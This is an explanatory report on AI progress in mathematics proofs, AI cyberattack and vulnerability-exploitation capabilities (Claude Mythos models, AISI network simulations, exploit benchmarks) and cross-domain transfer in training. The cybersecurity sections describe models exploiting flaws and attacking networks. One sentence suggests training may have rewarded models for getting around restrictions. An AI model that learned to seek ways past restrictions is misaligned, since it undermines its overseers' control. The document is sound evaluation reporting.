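A list of solved problems is hard to interpret without knowing how many problems the model tried and how much computing power it used. OpenAI disclosed some of this for the October release. It gave the model about 4,000 problems, so the 372 groups of results imply a success rate of roughly 9%, or 6% counting only the claimed full solutions. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says the average result took about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate the cost of that computation at $100 to $1,000.

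If the failures took as long as the successes, OpenAI used about 12,000 hours in total, or 32 hours for each group of results. That is little time by the standards of mathematical research, so a 9% success rate is quite useful if someone can tell the successes from the failures. Without Lean or another reliable check, mathematicians might have to read about ten attempts to find one that succeeded.

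Nearly all of these results came from a single agent answering a single prompt. But the September proof about fluids took a large swarm of agents and reportedly millions of dollars' worth of computing, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*. On these rough figures, the proof cost at least a thousand times as much as a single-agent result. OpenAI excluded the new result on the zeta function from its standard procedure, and Leech and colleagues infer that this result needed far more than three hours.

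More computation therefore seems to matter for the hardest problems, but we can't tell from these figures how quickly the success rate rises with computation, because the small and large runs were on different problems. A swarm might have solved many of the 3,600 or so problems that the single agent failed on, or almost none of them. To find out, OpenAI would have to run the same problems under several fixed computation limits and report every failure. Knowing whether extra attempts use different ideas would also help.

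### Gowers on counterexamples

Models are uneven within mathematics too. In *The spiky mathematical intelligence of LLMs*, Vatter, a mathematics professor who has used them for several years, describes models that solve problems people need years of study to approach and then make mistakes in basic logic. Gowers observed that nearly all the famous problems language models had settled by August 2026 were resolved by counterexamples, including the ones about distances, polynomial maps, groups and coloured triangles. Models had also proved difficult theorems, but he thought their best counterexamples were stronger.

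The term "counterexample" is hard to define because not every object that shows a general claim to be false counts as one. Gowers gives the example of a theorem of the Russian mathematician Ivan Vinogradov, that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes. One could say that Vinogradov found a number *N* beyond which there are no exceptions, and so refuted the claim that there is always a larger exception. But nobody would call *N* a counterexample, because the hard part was showing that the three primes always exist.

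He compares this with a result that Efim Gluskin proved in 1981 about spaces with different ways of measuring length. The distance *d* between two such spaces measures how different they are, and in *n* dimensions it can't exceed *n*. Written out, the two results have almost the same form:

- **Vinogradov:** there is an *N* such that, for every odd *n* ≥ *N*, there are primes *p*, *q* and *r* with *p* + *q* + *r* = *n*.
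- **Gluskin:** there is a *c* > 0 such that, for every *n*, there are *n*-dimensional spaces *X* and *Y* with *d*(*X*, *Y*) ≥ *cn*.

Mathematicians call Vinogradov's result a theorem and Gluskin's an example or counterexample. Gowers thinks this is because the two problems are hard in different ways. Vinogradov had to make three primes add up to exactly *n*, whereas it is trivial to find spaces with *n* dimensions and hard to make them far apart. Another reason logical form is a poor guide to this distinction is that "for every *x* there is a *y*" can usually be rewritten as "there is a rule that gives a suitable *y* for every *x*".

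The word "counterexample" also usually implies that mathematicians had good reason to believe the claim it refutes. Gowers doubts that many experts strongly believed every group was sofic, so he would call OpenAI's group an example, although OpenAI called it a counterexample in its paper.

Gowers doubts that models have a special talent for proving that something exists, which is one possible explanation of why they might be good at finding such objects. His reason is that nearly all mathematical research involves looking for something, even when the goal is a general theorem. For instance, someone proving a theorem by induction may need to find a stronger statement that makes the induction work.

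Gowers prefers an explanation based on two things models clearly have, wide knowledge and the speed to make many failed attempts. These should help with some ways of finding an example, such as trying standard objects in turn, choosing an object at random, or building one piece by piece to meet a list of easy conditions. They should help less with starting from a vague object and filling in its details as the proof requires, or with studying why a guess failed in order to make a better one. Those methods need a sense of whether an approach is making progress, which he calls "nose".

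Intuition for which moves are promising could matter because it shrinks the search. With ten plausible moves at each of 20 steps, there are 10²⁰ paths, far too many for any computer to search. A mathematician who can reliably rule out eight of the ten moves at each step has only about a million paths left.

Gowers's evidence that models lack this sense is mostly his own experience. GPT-5.6 Pro often replied that it had reduced his question to a narrower one. This sounded promising at first, but after five such replies there was no real progress. He also observes that experts are often amazed by an AI solution, then look more closely and find that a suitable specialist could have reached it with a small hint. He suggests that models might be slow to acquire nose because published proofs leave out the dead ends, and because a system that can search widely has little need to be selective. He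 proposes penalising models in training for exploring too many dead ends. One could test his explanation by giving weaker models with limited access to the mathematical literature a carefully designed set of problems and seeing which kinds they solve.

The pattern Gowers described did not last long. Leech and colleagues classified only 78 of the 372 October results (21%) as counterexamples. That count alone doesn't contradict him, because he was writing about the most famous results. But the new limit on the zeta function's zeros and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis are general theorems at least as famous as anything on his list. The Yang–Mills result also supports his doubts about definitions, because it proves that something exists, but calling it an example would be odd.

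His explanation has held up better than the pattern. The paper on the zeta function says it makes two existing methods compatible. The Yang–Mills proof extends a programme that the mathematician Tadeusz Balaban began in the 1980s, and the physicist Edward Witten believes that ten Balabans would have finished it by the 1990s. For the Riemann hypothesis, a person supplied at least some of the judgement about what to try. Alpöge chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood. But Claude then supplied key steps, and Rajagopal had said in May that the central idea in ChatGPT's proof was "completely original" as far as he could tell. Nobody outside the companies knows how many dead ends the models explored, so it is still unclear whether his explanation is right.

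### Whether mathematics is a special case

Kruer argues that results like these are weak evidence about AI's prospects elsewhere, because pure mathematics is the best possible case. A theorem's statement already specifies the task exactly, and mathematicians have often examined it for decades. Its Lean version uses well-tested definitions, and the proof checker is built to resist false proofs. Most work has nothing comparable. In chip design, where exact specifications are common, Kruer says a typical project has about three engineers specifying and checking the design for each one who produces it. If other fields need the same effort, specifying a task for an AI system could take more work than doing it.

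This argument fits the evidence on verifiable rewards and applies even within mathematics. The Riemann hypothesis was a nearly perfect case because its statement was already in Mathlib. For Yang–Mills theory, five physicists took about two weeks to convince themselves that the formal proof addressed the right problem. Hansen's findings show that a mismatch between proof and problem can remain even when the Lean proof is probably right.

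But exact problem statements can't be the whole explanation. The Riemann hypothesis had been stated precisely since 1859, and mathematicians had used proof checkers for decades, yet few experts expected AI to solve such problems so soon. Gowers had not necessarily expected to see the colouring problem solved in his lifetime. In August 2026, when the computer scientist Dana Moshkovitz suggested that AI might one day settle another well-known conjecture, a colleague thought she was joking. OpenAI's October release contained a claimed solution to that conjecture. The models had become better at finding proofs, and the exactness of the problems does not explain why they improved so quickly.

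It also matters whether a model needs an exact check only while it trains or every time it works. If it needs one every time, Kruer's costs apply to each new task. More than half of the October results had no complete Lean proof. If most of these are correct, models can do sound mathematics without a formal check on each result, but specialists will have to read the manuscripts to determine whether they are.

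## Cybersecurity: by-product of coding skill or target of training

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it gave only to selected partners, largely because of the model's skill at hacking. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reported that it could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. They said Anthropic had not explicitly trained it to do this. If so, the ability was a by-product of training for other things, and other developers' models may gain it even if the developers don't want it. If Anthropic did train the model on security tasks, this is another case of a developer choosing a task that a program can check, and developers could limit the ability by choosing other tasks.

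### Four kinds of security work

Security work includes finding flaws, exploiting them, breaking into networks and repairing code. A flaw, or vulnerability, is a mistake that lets someone make a program misbehave. For example, a photo viewer might crash on a damaged file because its author assumed every file would be intact. To exploit the flaw, an attacker has to turn the crash into something useful, such as making the viewer run the attacker's instructions. Breaking into a company's network can take many steps from one computer to the next, and may depend more on outdated software and reused passwords than on newly found flaws. Repairing the viewer means changing its code so that damaged files no longer crash it and intact ones still open.

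A programmer tracking down an ordinary bug reads the code, guesses which input it mishandles, runs it to check, and guesses again if wrong. Someone looking for a security flaw does much the same with the same tools. Exploiting the flaw also takes detailed knowledge of how a computer arranges its memory, which most programmers rarely need. We might therefore expect training on code to help more with finding flaws than with exploiting them.

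Success at both tasks is unusually easy to check. A standard tool monitors a program's memory as it runs and reports any illegal access, so testers can confirm a claimed memory flaw by seeing whether it triggers a report. Carlini and colleagues say that Anthropic sent Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, 112 flaws found by an earlier model, and that all of them were real. To check an exploit, testers can put a random string where the model should not be able to reach it and see whether the model returns it, as in a capture-the-flag task.

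Checking for crashes misses serious flaws that don't cause one, such as a hospital website showing one patient another patient's records. Checking for a retrieved string doesn't show how the model got it. ExploitGym is a benchmark of 898 real flaws that developers have since fixed. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos Preview retrieved the string in 226 of its tasks, but a grading model judged that it had used the intended flaw in only 157.

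### Finding flaws

Carlini and colleagues searched for flaws by running many copies of Mythos Preview, each starting from a different file in a project. In OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, a thousand runs turned up a 27-year-old flaw and several dozen lesser findings for under $20,000. The run that found the old flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed. A search like this is practical because each run costs about $20 and an automatic check saves people from reading a thousand reports. Nobody had reported these flaws before, so the model can't have remembered them from its training text.

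The old flaws show that the model is good at this task, but not how much better it is than earlier models. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found that the number of serious flaws reported for 21 notable organisations was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But the number of flaws people find also depends on how hard they look. Anthropic was giving its partners up to $100 million in credits to use the model, and OpenAI had its own programme. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* later announced another $35 million in credits for open-source security. With the same budget, people using an earlier model might have found many of the same flaws.

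The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, got more modest results from Mythos Preview, which found one low-severity flaw in their code and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found more advanced problems than earlier tools had. There may have been little left to find, because curl is one of the most heavily audited projects in the world and its maintainers had already used several AI scanners on it. Epoch AI takes the result as a sign that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws. It also cites a claim by AISLE, a security start-up, that some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. However, recognising a known flaw is probably easier than finding a new one in a large project.

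Anthropic's partners were more impressed. Mozilla considered Mythos Preview as good as elite security researchers, although the model found no new classes of flaw. The security company Palo Alto Networks said the latest models, including OpenAI's, had done a year's worth of testing in under three weeks. Neither company's report was a controlled comparison with an older model on the same budget.

Epoch AI concludes that the model's advantage in finding flaws probably comes from raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws are important. There is some direct evidence on its judgement of importance. Expert contractors reviewed 198 of the model's reports for Anthropic and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89%. Carlini and colleagues give no equivalent figure for an earlier model, so this doesn't show how much the model's judgement had improved.

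### Exploiting flaws

The evidence of a leap is much better for exploitation. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 found a set of flaws in Firefox, which Mozilla then fixed. Carlini and colleagues report that Opus 4.6 turned these flaws into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. In a repeat of the experiment, Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits and gained partial control in another 29 attempts.

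Anthropic now uses a version of this test with 250 attempts per model, five for each of 50 types of crash. The model receives the crashes, decides which one to use, and tries to build an exploit that reads and copies a secret. The test includes only the part of Firefox that runs JavaScript, not the browser's outer defences, so a success would not be enough to take over a real user's computer. Because the model can choose the most promising crash, many of its successes may rely on the same few flaws.

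Anthropic's *System Cards* for Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5 (both 2026) give results for several models on this test and two others. One has about 830 starting points in 228 open-source projects, where the model has to find a flaw without clues and then exploit it. The other, ExploitBench, uses 41 known flaws in the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. Programs check how many of 16 abilities the model gains, up to complete control. All these results were obtained without the safeguards that normally block such requests.

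| | Firefox: working exploit | Firefox: at least partial control | Open-source projects: at least a crash | Open-source projects: full control | ExploitBench: average out of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 (April) | 1.2% | 35.2% | – | 0 targets | 3.7 |
| Opus 4.8 (May) | 8.8% | 68.8% | 38.5% | 0 targets | 5.6 |
| Mythos Preview (April) | 70.8% | 86.8% | 76.7% | 12 targets | 9.9 |
| Opus 5 (July) | 52.4% | 87.2% | 79.4% | 4 targets | 10.1 |
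| Mythos 5 (June) | 88.4% | 90.0% | 80% | 13 targets | 10.8 |

Counting only finished exploits makes the improvement look more abrupt than it was. Opus 4.8 gained at least partial control in more than two-thirds of its attempts on Firefox but finished an exploit in fewer than one in ten. If an exploit took ten steps, each with the same independent chance of success, Opus 4.7's 1.2% success rate would mean 64% per step, and Mythos Preview's 70.8% would mean 97%. That is still a large gain, but broad improvements in reading code and correcting mistakes could produce it more easily than the sixty-fold rise in finished exploits suggests.

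Other researchers designed ExploitBench and ExploitGym, although Anthropic ran its own models on them. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues report that Mythos Preview gained complete control using 21 of ExploitBench's 41 flaws. No other model they compared did so with the same software, although one did with two flaws using a proprietary set-up. On ExploitGym, Mythos Preview succeeded with the intended flaw 157 times and Opus 4.6 did so 15 times. In one ExploitBench attempt, Mythos Preview carried out a plan that Seunghyun Lee, one of the benchmark's creators, had discussed privately with another expert and dismissed as too complex. Lee knew of no public information about that approach to the flaw, so the model was probably not repeating something it had read.

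Epoch AI combined about fifteen security benchmarks into a single score, the Cyber-ECI, using a modified version of the method behind its general index. On this score, Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months). The intervals overlap, but Epoch AI considers Mythos Preview much better at exploitation. It attributes some of the earlier doubt about this to tests on which both models could score near the maximum, and some to testers using an early version of Mythos Preview that was much weaker than the one Anthropic gave to partners.

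The Cyber-ECI mostly measures exploitation, and only one of its benchmarks explicitly tests defence. Epoch AI had to estimate the highest possible score on some tests. It used 65% for ExploitGym because many of the flaws it includes probably can't give an attacker control. Comparisons between developers can also be rough. For CyScenarioBench, a test of multi-stage attacks, Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* notes that different laboratories' scores come from different tasks, though the company that made the test had told Epoch AI that the scores were comparable.

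### Breaking into simulated networks

An attacker with a working exploit may still have much to do before reaching the data they want. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* tested models first on separate exercises and then on whole attacks. Before April 2025, no model could complete AISI's expert-level capture-the-flag tasks. Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of attempts, averaged over five runs with up to 50 million tokens each.

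Capturing The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network, requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 each had ten attempts with up to 100 million tokens per attempt. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three attempts, and it averaged 22 steps compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. Three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. Mythos Preview was still making progress when it reached the token limit, so AISI expects that a larger budget would have raised its score.

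As with the long computer tasks described earlier, small gains in reliability at each step greatly raise the chance of completing an attack this long. A model can therefore go from never finishing to finishing often without learning any new kind of attack.

AISI's later tests included harder networks, and Anthropic reported the findings in Opus 5's system card. Opus 5 completed The Last Ones in eight of ten attempts, which AISI considered comparable to both Mythos models. Another network, Doing Life, adds basic protections such as antivirus software on every machine. No model had completed it by July, but Opus 5 reached step 22 of 23 on its best attempt. Mythos Preview was the only model to have completed Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system, and it did so in three of ten attempts. In an earlier AISI test, Mythos Preview had failed in the ordinary office part of that network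 rather than the industrial part.

These networks were easier targets than real ones because they were small, the model started inside with a stated objective, and nobody responded when it set off an alarm. AISI concluded from its July results that Opus 5 and the two Mythos models could attack small, weakly protected company networks once they had access. GPT-6.2 Astra also faced no human defenders when it succeeded on AISI's hardest simulation in November, so that result doesn't show how such models would fare against a company that actively defended its network.

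### Repairing code

Of the four, repair is the most like ordinary programming, but there is much less evidence about it. Carlini and colleagues say the same improvements made Mythos Preview better at both exploiting and fixing flaws. In the month before Mythos Preview's release, Anthropic described Opus 4.6 as much better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them.

1Password, which makes a password manager, got less encouraging results when it had Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 write repairs for security flaws. It found only about a quarter of the repairs acceptable. The rest failed to fix the flaw properly or changed how the application worked, and about 5% of the repairs introduced new flaws. The study can't show whether repair has lagged behind exploitation within the same model, because it did not include a Mythos model and Opus 4.8 was still poor at exploitation.

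Skill at repairing flaws may be harder to train than skill at exploiting them, because repairs are harder to check. A program can check an exploit by confirming that it works once. A repair has to stop every input that triggers the flaw without breaking the rest of the program. Suppose someone repairs the photo viewer by making it reject any file over a certain size. The damaged file no longer crashes it, so the simplest test passes, but the viewer also rejects many good photographs. Better tests would catch this, but somebody has to write them for each program.

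Mythos Preview found flaws faster than people could repair them. When Anthropic announced the model, developers had fully fixed fewer than 1% of the potential flaws it had found. This figure is weak evidence of how well the model writes repairs, because Anthropic had people check its most serious findings before reporting them, and maintainers then needed time to respond.

### Whether Anthropic trained for it

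Carlini and colleagues attribute Mythos Preview's security skills to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy. This is plausible for finding flaws, which is close to debugging, and for long attacks, where an agent that notices its mistakes and keeps going has a large advantage. The large improvement in exploitation is harder to explain this way, because exploitation needs more specialised knowledge, though the pretraining data may have included a good deal about it.

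Some outside observers, who have no inside information, think it more likely that Anthropic trained the model directly on security tasks. Security is close to ideal for RLVR because models can practise on a vast stock of open-source software and success is easy to check. Anthropic already trained models to work as coding agents, which requires much of the same infrastructure, and its own safety tests could have supplied ready-made exercises. A model that could already program would also succeed often enough for the training to work. The observers point out that Mythos Preview improved most in security, less in software engineering, and even less in most other areas, much as one would expect after training aimed at security.

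The argument shows that Anthropic could have trained for security, but not that it did, and Anthropic's own account contradicts the claim that it did. The uneven improvement is better evidence for that claim. The Cyber-ECI can be compared only loosely with METR's finding, quoted in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5, that Mythos 5 was roughly on trend in general ability. METR tested a different model on a small set of software tasks, which it said were not hard enough to set an upper limit on what the model could do. Because an exploit can require a long chain of steps, a moderate general improvement can also produce a large jump in finished exploits.

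Part of the disagreement may come from the word "explicitly". A developer might train a model to repair memory errors in open-source projects and consider this ordinary software engineering, though it is also good practice at finding security flaws. Anthropic could then truthfully say it had not explicitly trained for hacking, and outside observers could be right that training had included much of the necessary practice. A third suggestion is that training sometimes rewarded models for getting around restrictions, which might have taught them to look for ways past restrictions more generally.

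If other developers trailed Mythos Preview because they lacked security exercises, they should be able to match it by creating similar ones, even for smaller models. OpenAI's later success on AISI's simulations doesn't show whether such exercises made the difference, because OpenAI's models had also improved in general. A model that was mediocre at ordinary programming but excellent at exploitation would be much better evidence for direct training.

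### What Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 add

Anthropic's later models come closer to an experiment. Anthropic said in its July launch announcement, *Introducing Claude Opus 5*, that it had intentionally avoided training Opus 5 and its predecessor, Opus 4.8, on security tasks. In the Opus 5 system card, it said it had not deliberately trained the model on these tasks and attributed the model's skills to general improvement. It had not mentioned the policy in the security section of the Opus 4.8 system card in May.

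Anthropic said that while training Opus 4.7, released in April, it "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" the model's security abilities, which is different from leaving them out of training. We can't tell whether those efforts worked, because we have no results for a copy of the model trained without them. The rise from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 is also hard to interpret, since some of it may come from Anthropic doing less to hold the later model back.

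The comparison between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 is therefore more useful, because Anthropic says it avoided security training for both. In two months, the number of working Firefox exploits rose from 22 to 131 out of 250 attempts. The share of starting points in open-source projects where the model caused at least a crash rose from 38.5% to 79.4%. If Anthropic's description is accurate, security skills can improve very quickly without deliberate security training. General training can also bring a model close to Mythos Preview, whose results started the dispute, even if Mythos Preview gained its skills differently. Opus 5 scored slightly higher than Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, though it was behind on Firefox and gained full control of fewer targets in open-source projects.

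Opus 5 is almost as good as Mythos 5 at finding flaws, but worse at exploiting them. The two models caused at least a crash from 79.4% and 80% of the starting points, respectively. But Mythos 5 produced 221 working Firefox exploits, compared with 131 for Opus 5, and gained full control of 13 targets in open-source projects, compared with four. It also completed 47.0% of the multi-stage challenges that Anthropic used from CyScenarioBench, while Opus 5 completed 33.7% and Opus 4.8 completed 24.4%. We would expect this pattern if general coding skill were enough to find flaws but exploiting them also took specialised practice.

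The size of the gap depends on the test. Anthropic's launch announcement illustrates it with the open-source projects, where the numbers are small. If the models were equally good, chance would produce a split at least as uneven as 13 to 4 about one time in twenty. The Firefox result is much stronger evidence of a gap. The gap is narrower on ExploitBench, where Opus 5 produced 99 complete exploits and Mythos 5 produced 132. Anthropic has since reported that a newer model, Mythos 5.1, substantially outperforms Opus 5 on all three tests.

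These results don't show that security training caused the gap, because it isn't clear whether Mythos 5 had any. Anthropic said it had not explicitly trained for these abilities, but it was referring to Mythos Preview, not Mythos 5. Anthropic also says it avoided such training for the Opus models, which might suggest that it treated the Mythos models differently, but this is only an inference from the wording of its announcements.

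The models also differ in other ways that could matter. *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, a news report on the release, lists Opus 5's size, design, training data and methods as undisclosed. Opus 5 costs half as much to use as Fable 5, which has the same weights as Mythos 5 but stronger safeguards. Opus 5 may therefore be a smaller model, although companies also set prices for commercial reasons. A larger model might store more of the specialised detail that exploitation requires. Weaker general programming skill is a less likely explanation, because Opus 5 matched or beat Fable 5 on several coding tests.

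Keeping security out of a model's training is also hard. Opus 5's training data included text from other models, and if stronger models wrote some of it, Opus 5 could have learned habits from them that are useful in security. Its knowledge extends to May 2026, by which time Mozilla had fixed the Firefox flaws and people had published a great deal about Mythos Preview. Training on text about flaws like those in the tests might explain some of its lead over Opus 4.8.

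A cleaner experiment would give two copies of one base model the same post-training, except that only one would practise security tasks. The developer would have to decide which tasks count as security. If it removed only exercises in attacking systems from one copy's training, both copies would still learn to find and fix memory errors, and the result would show how much the attack exercises added. Removing all work on memory errors would test the by-product explanation more thoroughly, but it would also make that copy worse at programming.

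## What training in one domain does for performance in another

Since 2025, several research groups have trained small open models on one kind of task and tested them on others. They disagree about how much carries over, partly because they used different training methods.

### How far mathematical gains carry over

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) first tested more than 20 reasoning models whose weights anyone can download. They tested the models on mathematics, other kinds of reasoning (such as programming, planning and science questions), and tasks that need little reasoning, such as following formatting instructions. Most of the models that did well at mathematics failed to carry their gains over to other domains. Models trained by reinforcement learning carried their gains over better than models fine-tuned on written solutions,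 whatever their size or family. But the models also differed in their training data and much else, so this survey can't show what caused the difference.

The researchers summarised each model's results in a transferability index, which starts from the relative gain on each benchmark:

relative gain = (score after training − score before) / score before

transferability index = 100 × (average relative gain on the target tests) / (average relative gain on the mathematics tests)

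An index of 50 means that the model's relative improvement on the target tests was half its relative improvement in mathematics. A negative index means that the model got worse at the target tests as it got better at mathematics.

In their own controlled experiment, the researchers used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-14B-Base, a base model with 14 billion weights from the Chinese company Alibaba, on about 47,000 mathematics problems. The first four rows of the table are mathematics tests. The others cover conversational questions (CoQA), common sense about time (MC-TACO), following instructions (IFEval) and recognising invented statements (HaluEval).

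| | Before | After | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 13.0 | 55.7 | 328% |
| AIME 2025 | 9.3 | 38.0 | 309% |
| MATH-500 | 60.4 | 87.8 | 45% |
| OlympiadBench | 27.9 | 33.8 | 21% |
| CoQA | 10.0 | 28.2 | 182% |
| MC-TACO | 67.7 | 74.0 | 9% |
| IFEval | 69.2 | 70.0 | 1% |
| HaluEval | 35.7 | 40.7 | 14% |

The average relative gain is 176% for mathematics and 52% for the other four tests, so the index is 100 × 0.516 / 1.759, or about 29.

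Most of that figure comes from CoQA. Across the other three tests, the average gain is 8% and the index is about 5. The base model got only 10% on CoQA, possibly because base models often continue a text when they should give a short answer. If so, much of the apparent transfer came from learning to answer questions at all.

The index can also mislead because it is a ratio, so the scores themselves are a better guide. One copy of the model, fine-tuned on solutions without long reasoning, had an index of −250, while another, fine-tuned on solutions with long reasoning, had an index of −41. Yet the first copy's average on the four non-mathematical tests fell less, from 45.7% to 29.0%, while the second's fell to 21.1%. The first copy's index was lower only because it had gained so little at mathematics.

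### Training on a model's own answers

The copy fine-tuned on long reasoning and the copy trained by reinforcement learning make a good comparison because both used the same problems. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, wrote the solutions for fine-tuning, and the researchers kept only those that reached the right answer. The copies' average mathematics scores were fairly close, at 49.8% after fine-tuning and 53.8% after reinforcement learning.

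The model fine-tuned on mathematics and the one trained on it with reinforcement learning were much further apart on other benchmarks. On LiveCodeBench, which tests coding, the base model scored 29.7%. Fine-tuning lowered this to 21.9%, and reinforcement learning raised it to 40.6%. On IFEval, which tests instruction following, fine-tuning lowered the score from 69.2% to 42.3%, while reinforcement learning left it almost unchanged.

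The copy that learned from rewards also learned from its own writing, whereas the fine-tuned copy learned from another model's, so comparing them does not show whether rewards themselves teach general skills. The later version of *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, published at the ICML conference in 2026, concludes that the important difference is whose writing the model learns from. Training on text that the model has just written, which researchers call on-policy training, carried over better whether the model learned from rewards or from supervised examples. A developer can make supervised fine-tuning on-policy by, for example, having the model attempt each problem and then fine-tuning it on its own correct attempts.

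This might matter because, when a model learns to imitate a token to which it gave probability *p*, the update raises that token's internal score in proportion to 1 − *p*. The increase is about ten times as large for a token with a probability of 0.01 as for one with a probability of 0.9. A model's own text consists mostly of tokens to which it gave a high probability, so the increases are small. Another model's text contains more tokens that the model being trained would rarely have chosen, and some of them reflect habits of style unrelated to mathematics. Larger increases for those tokens are more likely to affect the model's answers to unrelated questions.

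Huan and colleagues found signs of this when they checked how highly the base model ranked each token in the trained copies' answers. The average token's rank had shifted by about one place after reinforcement learning and by more than ten after fine-tuning on solutions without long reasoning. Asked to write a resignation email, the copy fine-tuned on long reasoning filled its response with words such as "wait", "hmm" and "alternatively", which are useful in a long calculation but not in an email like this. This drift fits the explanation, though it might accompany the damage without causing it.

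*One-Token Rollout* (2025) provides separate support. It adds a technique from reinforcement learning to supervised fine-tuning, and this outperformed the standard method on tests of mathematics, code and general reasoning. The paper also attributes the better generalisation to on-policy data.

### Arithmetic practice and questions about Wikipedia

An experiment with invented problems gave a similar result. In *Learning from Synthetic Data Improves Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Kabra, Yin and colleagues (2026) used a program to generate 10,000 arithmetic word problems with worked solutions. They then tested models on HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from two Wikipedia articles. The model receives the relevant passages mixed with irrelevant ones, and earns partial credit when its answer overlaps with the correct one.

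| | Before training | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, 0.6 billion weights | 2.4 | 77.4 | 64.5 |
| HotpotQA, 0.6 billion weights | 35.7 | 40.0 | 47.9 |
| Arithmetic, 1.7 billion weights | 13.5 | 77.4 | 85.3 |
| HotpotQA, 1.7 billion weights | 59.4 | 57.6 | 66.6 |

The smaller model learned more arithmetic from fine-tuning than from reinforcement learning, but it improved more on HotpotQA after reinforcement learning. How well a model learns its training task is therefore a poor predictor of how much it will improve on other tasks.

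The researchers argue that reinforcement learning taught a general skill of chaining facts together. Their case is stronger than most because the word problems contain no facts about the world, so the models can't have improved by learning relevant facts. Training on questions about invented people, such as who is the nephew of a birdwatcher's friend, also helped with real questions. As this training went on, the smaller model's written reasoning included more of the correct intermediate answers, which suggests it improved at the steps as well as the final answer.

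But some of the gain came from presenting answers in the required format. As a control, Kabra and colleagues rewarded models only for putting the answer between the required markers, whether or not it was right. This raised the HotpotQA score of an older model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, from 2 to 43. For the 1.7-billion-weight model in the table, it raised the score from 59 to 64, which is most of the gain from arithmetic practice, though that difference is not large compared with the margin of error. For the smallest model, the control added only about 2 points, compared with 12 from arithmetic, so presentation can't explain much of its improvement.

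### Which domains help which

Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, compared six domains: mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles, questions about tables, and "simulation" (mostly predicting what a program would do without running it). For each domain, they trained separate copies of the Qwen2.5 base models with 7 and 32 billion weights on 3,000 problems.

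Mathematics, code and science improved after training on other domains, but logic, tables and simulation improved little unless the model was trained on them directly. Training on other domains helped with school competition problems and simple programs, but much less with the harder AIME and LiveCodeBench, and hardly at all with the hardest tests.

The researchers suspect that pretraining had covered mathematics, code and science so thoroughly that reinforcement learning on almost anything could bring out a model's ability in them. This would also explain why random rewards improved one Qwen model at mathematics. If they are right, transfer is easiest to find in domains where developers already have plenty of problems to train on and so need it least. However, the researchers inferred what pretraining had covered and did not measure it.

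Training mainly on mathematics can produce a model with narrow skills. Open-Reasoner-Zero, which another group trained this way, scored 47.5% on the 2024 AIME, while a model that Cheng, Hao and colleagues trained on all six domains from the same 32-billion-weight base scored 34.9%. On logic-grid puzzles, where the solver works out from clues who lives in which house, the mathematics model scored 0.5 out of 100 and the mixed model 45.2. The near-zero score is evidence that mathematical training helped little with these puzzles. The mixed model's score is not evidence of transfer, because that model had practised puzzles of this kind.

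Training on harder mathematics can reduce transfer to other domains. When the researchers removed easier problems from the training set, the 7-billion-weight model's AIME score rose from 15.8% to 21.7%. But the model scored 73.1% instead of 82.3% on HumanEval, a test of writing short programs, and did worse on one of two tests about tables. The HumanEval score had collapsed partway through training, so a developer tracking only the mathematics scores would have thought the run was going well.

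Hu and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Breaking Barriers*, where they compared existing models and trained new ones on single domains. Reinforcement learning greatly improved performance on tasks like those in the training data. Gains on other tasks were inconsistent and could disappear in domains that required a different pattern of reasoning.

### Two studies of visual reasoning

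Two 2026 studies of models that answer questions about images came to different conclusions about transfer. One of them, *Vero* (Sarch, Cai and colleagues, 2026), sorted tasks into six categories and trained a separate copy of a model on 100,000 examples from each. In a model with 7 billion weights, training on scientific and mathematical diagrams lowered the score for locating and counting objects by 3.3 points. The score for captions and instructions fell by 15.8 to 35.5 points after training on any other category. Training on spatial tasks, however, raised the score for diagrams by 3.5 points in this model and by 6.6 in a newer one with 8 billion weights.

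Some scores fell more because the model's habits changed than because it lost ability. In another run, the researchers trained the model on the five other categories together, and its score for captions and instructions fell from 64.8 to 26.8 because it started giving terse answers to everything. Adding guidelines to the prompt and changing the answer format raised the score to 47.7. Including captions and instructions in the training raised it to 70.6.

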